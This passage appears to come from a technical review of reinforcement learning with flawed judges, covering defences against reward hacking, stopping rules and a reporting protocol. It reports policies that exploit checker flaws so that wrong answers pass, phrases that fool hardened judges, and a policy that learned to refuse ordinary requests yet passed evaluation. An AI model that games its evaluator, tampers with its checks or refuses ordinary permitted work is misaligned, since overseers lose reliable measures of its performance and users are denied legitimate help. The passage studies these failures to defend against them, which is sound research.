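The most direct repair is to use a trusted judge some of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their flawed arithmetic checkers. When they used the correct checker once every 10 steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Runs that would have collapsed still did, slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required using the correct checker every 2 steps.

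In most cases the models kept the behaviour that triggered the flaw and learned to combine it with correct sums. The flawed checker then approved every response, which gave no training signal, so the models learned only from the steps with the correct checker. This repair would be expensive if people had to supply the correct verdicts. With 256 responses per step for 500 steps, they would have to label 12,800 responses if they supplied verdicts at one step in ten, and 64,000 at one step in two.

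*Hardening* a judge means training it on the responses that fool it. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, hardening reduced the average number of wrongly accepted responses during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a fresh search still found phrases that the hardened judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. So hardening worked for those training runs but would need repeating for new ones.

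Some flaws take less effort to remove at the source. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, checking 16 sample programs per task predicted which software tests would accept wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrong acceptances. In another study, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

Choosing the right items to label can matter more than labelling many of them. In an experiment where a model trained on its own majority votes, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the labels, but not when they chose the problems at random. This supports labelling the judge's highest-scored responses in step 3, although the experiment used self-generated rewards rather than a separate judge.

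The evidence for refitting a reward model every round is more mixed. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, refitting reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

These results come from few settings. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no method shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. A developer should therefore treat a repaired judge as a new one and repeat the whole procedure.

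### When to stop

Conservative policy iteration stops when its test finds no proposal with enough advantage. A developer can use a similar rule by setting a smallest worthwhile gain and stopping after, say, two rounds in a row that fail to show it. Some improvement may still be possible at that point, but it is probably too small for the planned test to detect. If each comparison cost a dollar, confirming a win rate of 51% would cost $15,500 per round, so the developer has to decide whether a one-point gain is worth that much.

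Even if the judge's score is still rising, a run should also end when within-prompt agreement stays near zero after a repair or when a loss to an earlier model returns after a rollback.

The developer should then release the last accepted model, not the one with the highest score on a test set shared by several rounds, because the highest score is the one most likely to be inflated by luck. If the release needs a performance figure, the developer should measure it on a new test set.

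### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol so that readers can compare studies of flawed checkers. Its main items are:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Judge or checker | Exact version and settings, how it extracts and grades answers, and separate details of the final evaluator |
| Its errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; results of deliberate attempts to fool it |
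| Training | A trusted score next to the training reward; both the final and the best checkpoint; several seeds; success over many attempts as well as on the first |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparisons with random rewards and rewards for format alone; tests newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Self-generated rewards | How often the rewards are correct, not only the majority answers |
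| Data | Checked reference answers, training examples filtered by true reward, and published verdicts and code |

Measuring the judge's errors at both the start and the end of training is the protocol's most useful check on an improvement claim, because it shows whether the policy has moved toward those errors. But the protocol is designed for comparing studies, not for approving individual rounds, so a developer who claims monotone improvement should also publish the acceptance rule, the number of comparisons in each round, the rejected rounds and the results against earlier models.

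### What the evaluator can't detect

All these tests guarantee improvement only as measured by their own evaluator. Wu and colleagues state that their error budget can't correct for a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator. They also require that the system under test must not be able to modify the evaluator or the records of past tests.

Repeated testing can select for the evaluator's flaws. If a developer keeps training and testing new candidates until one passes, a growing share of the candidates that pass will be ones the evaluator overrates. This happens even without training on the evaluator's scores, because the acceptance decision passes information from the evaluator to the next round.

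In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the policy that learned to refuse ordinary requests would have passed a test with either the gold judge or the public benchmark. More comparisons would only have increased confidence in the wrong verdict. The researchers found the refusals by inspecting 100 outputs, which takes very little work compared with the thousands of comparisons in a formal test.
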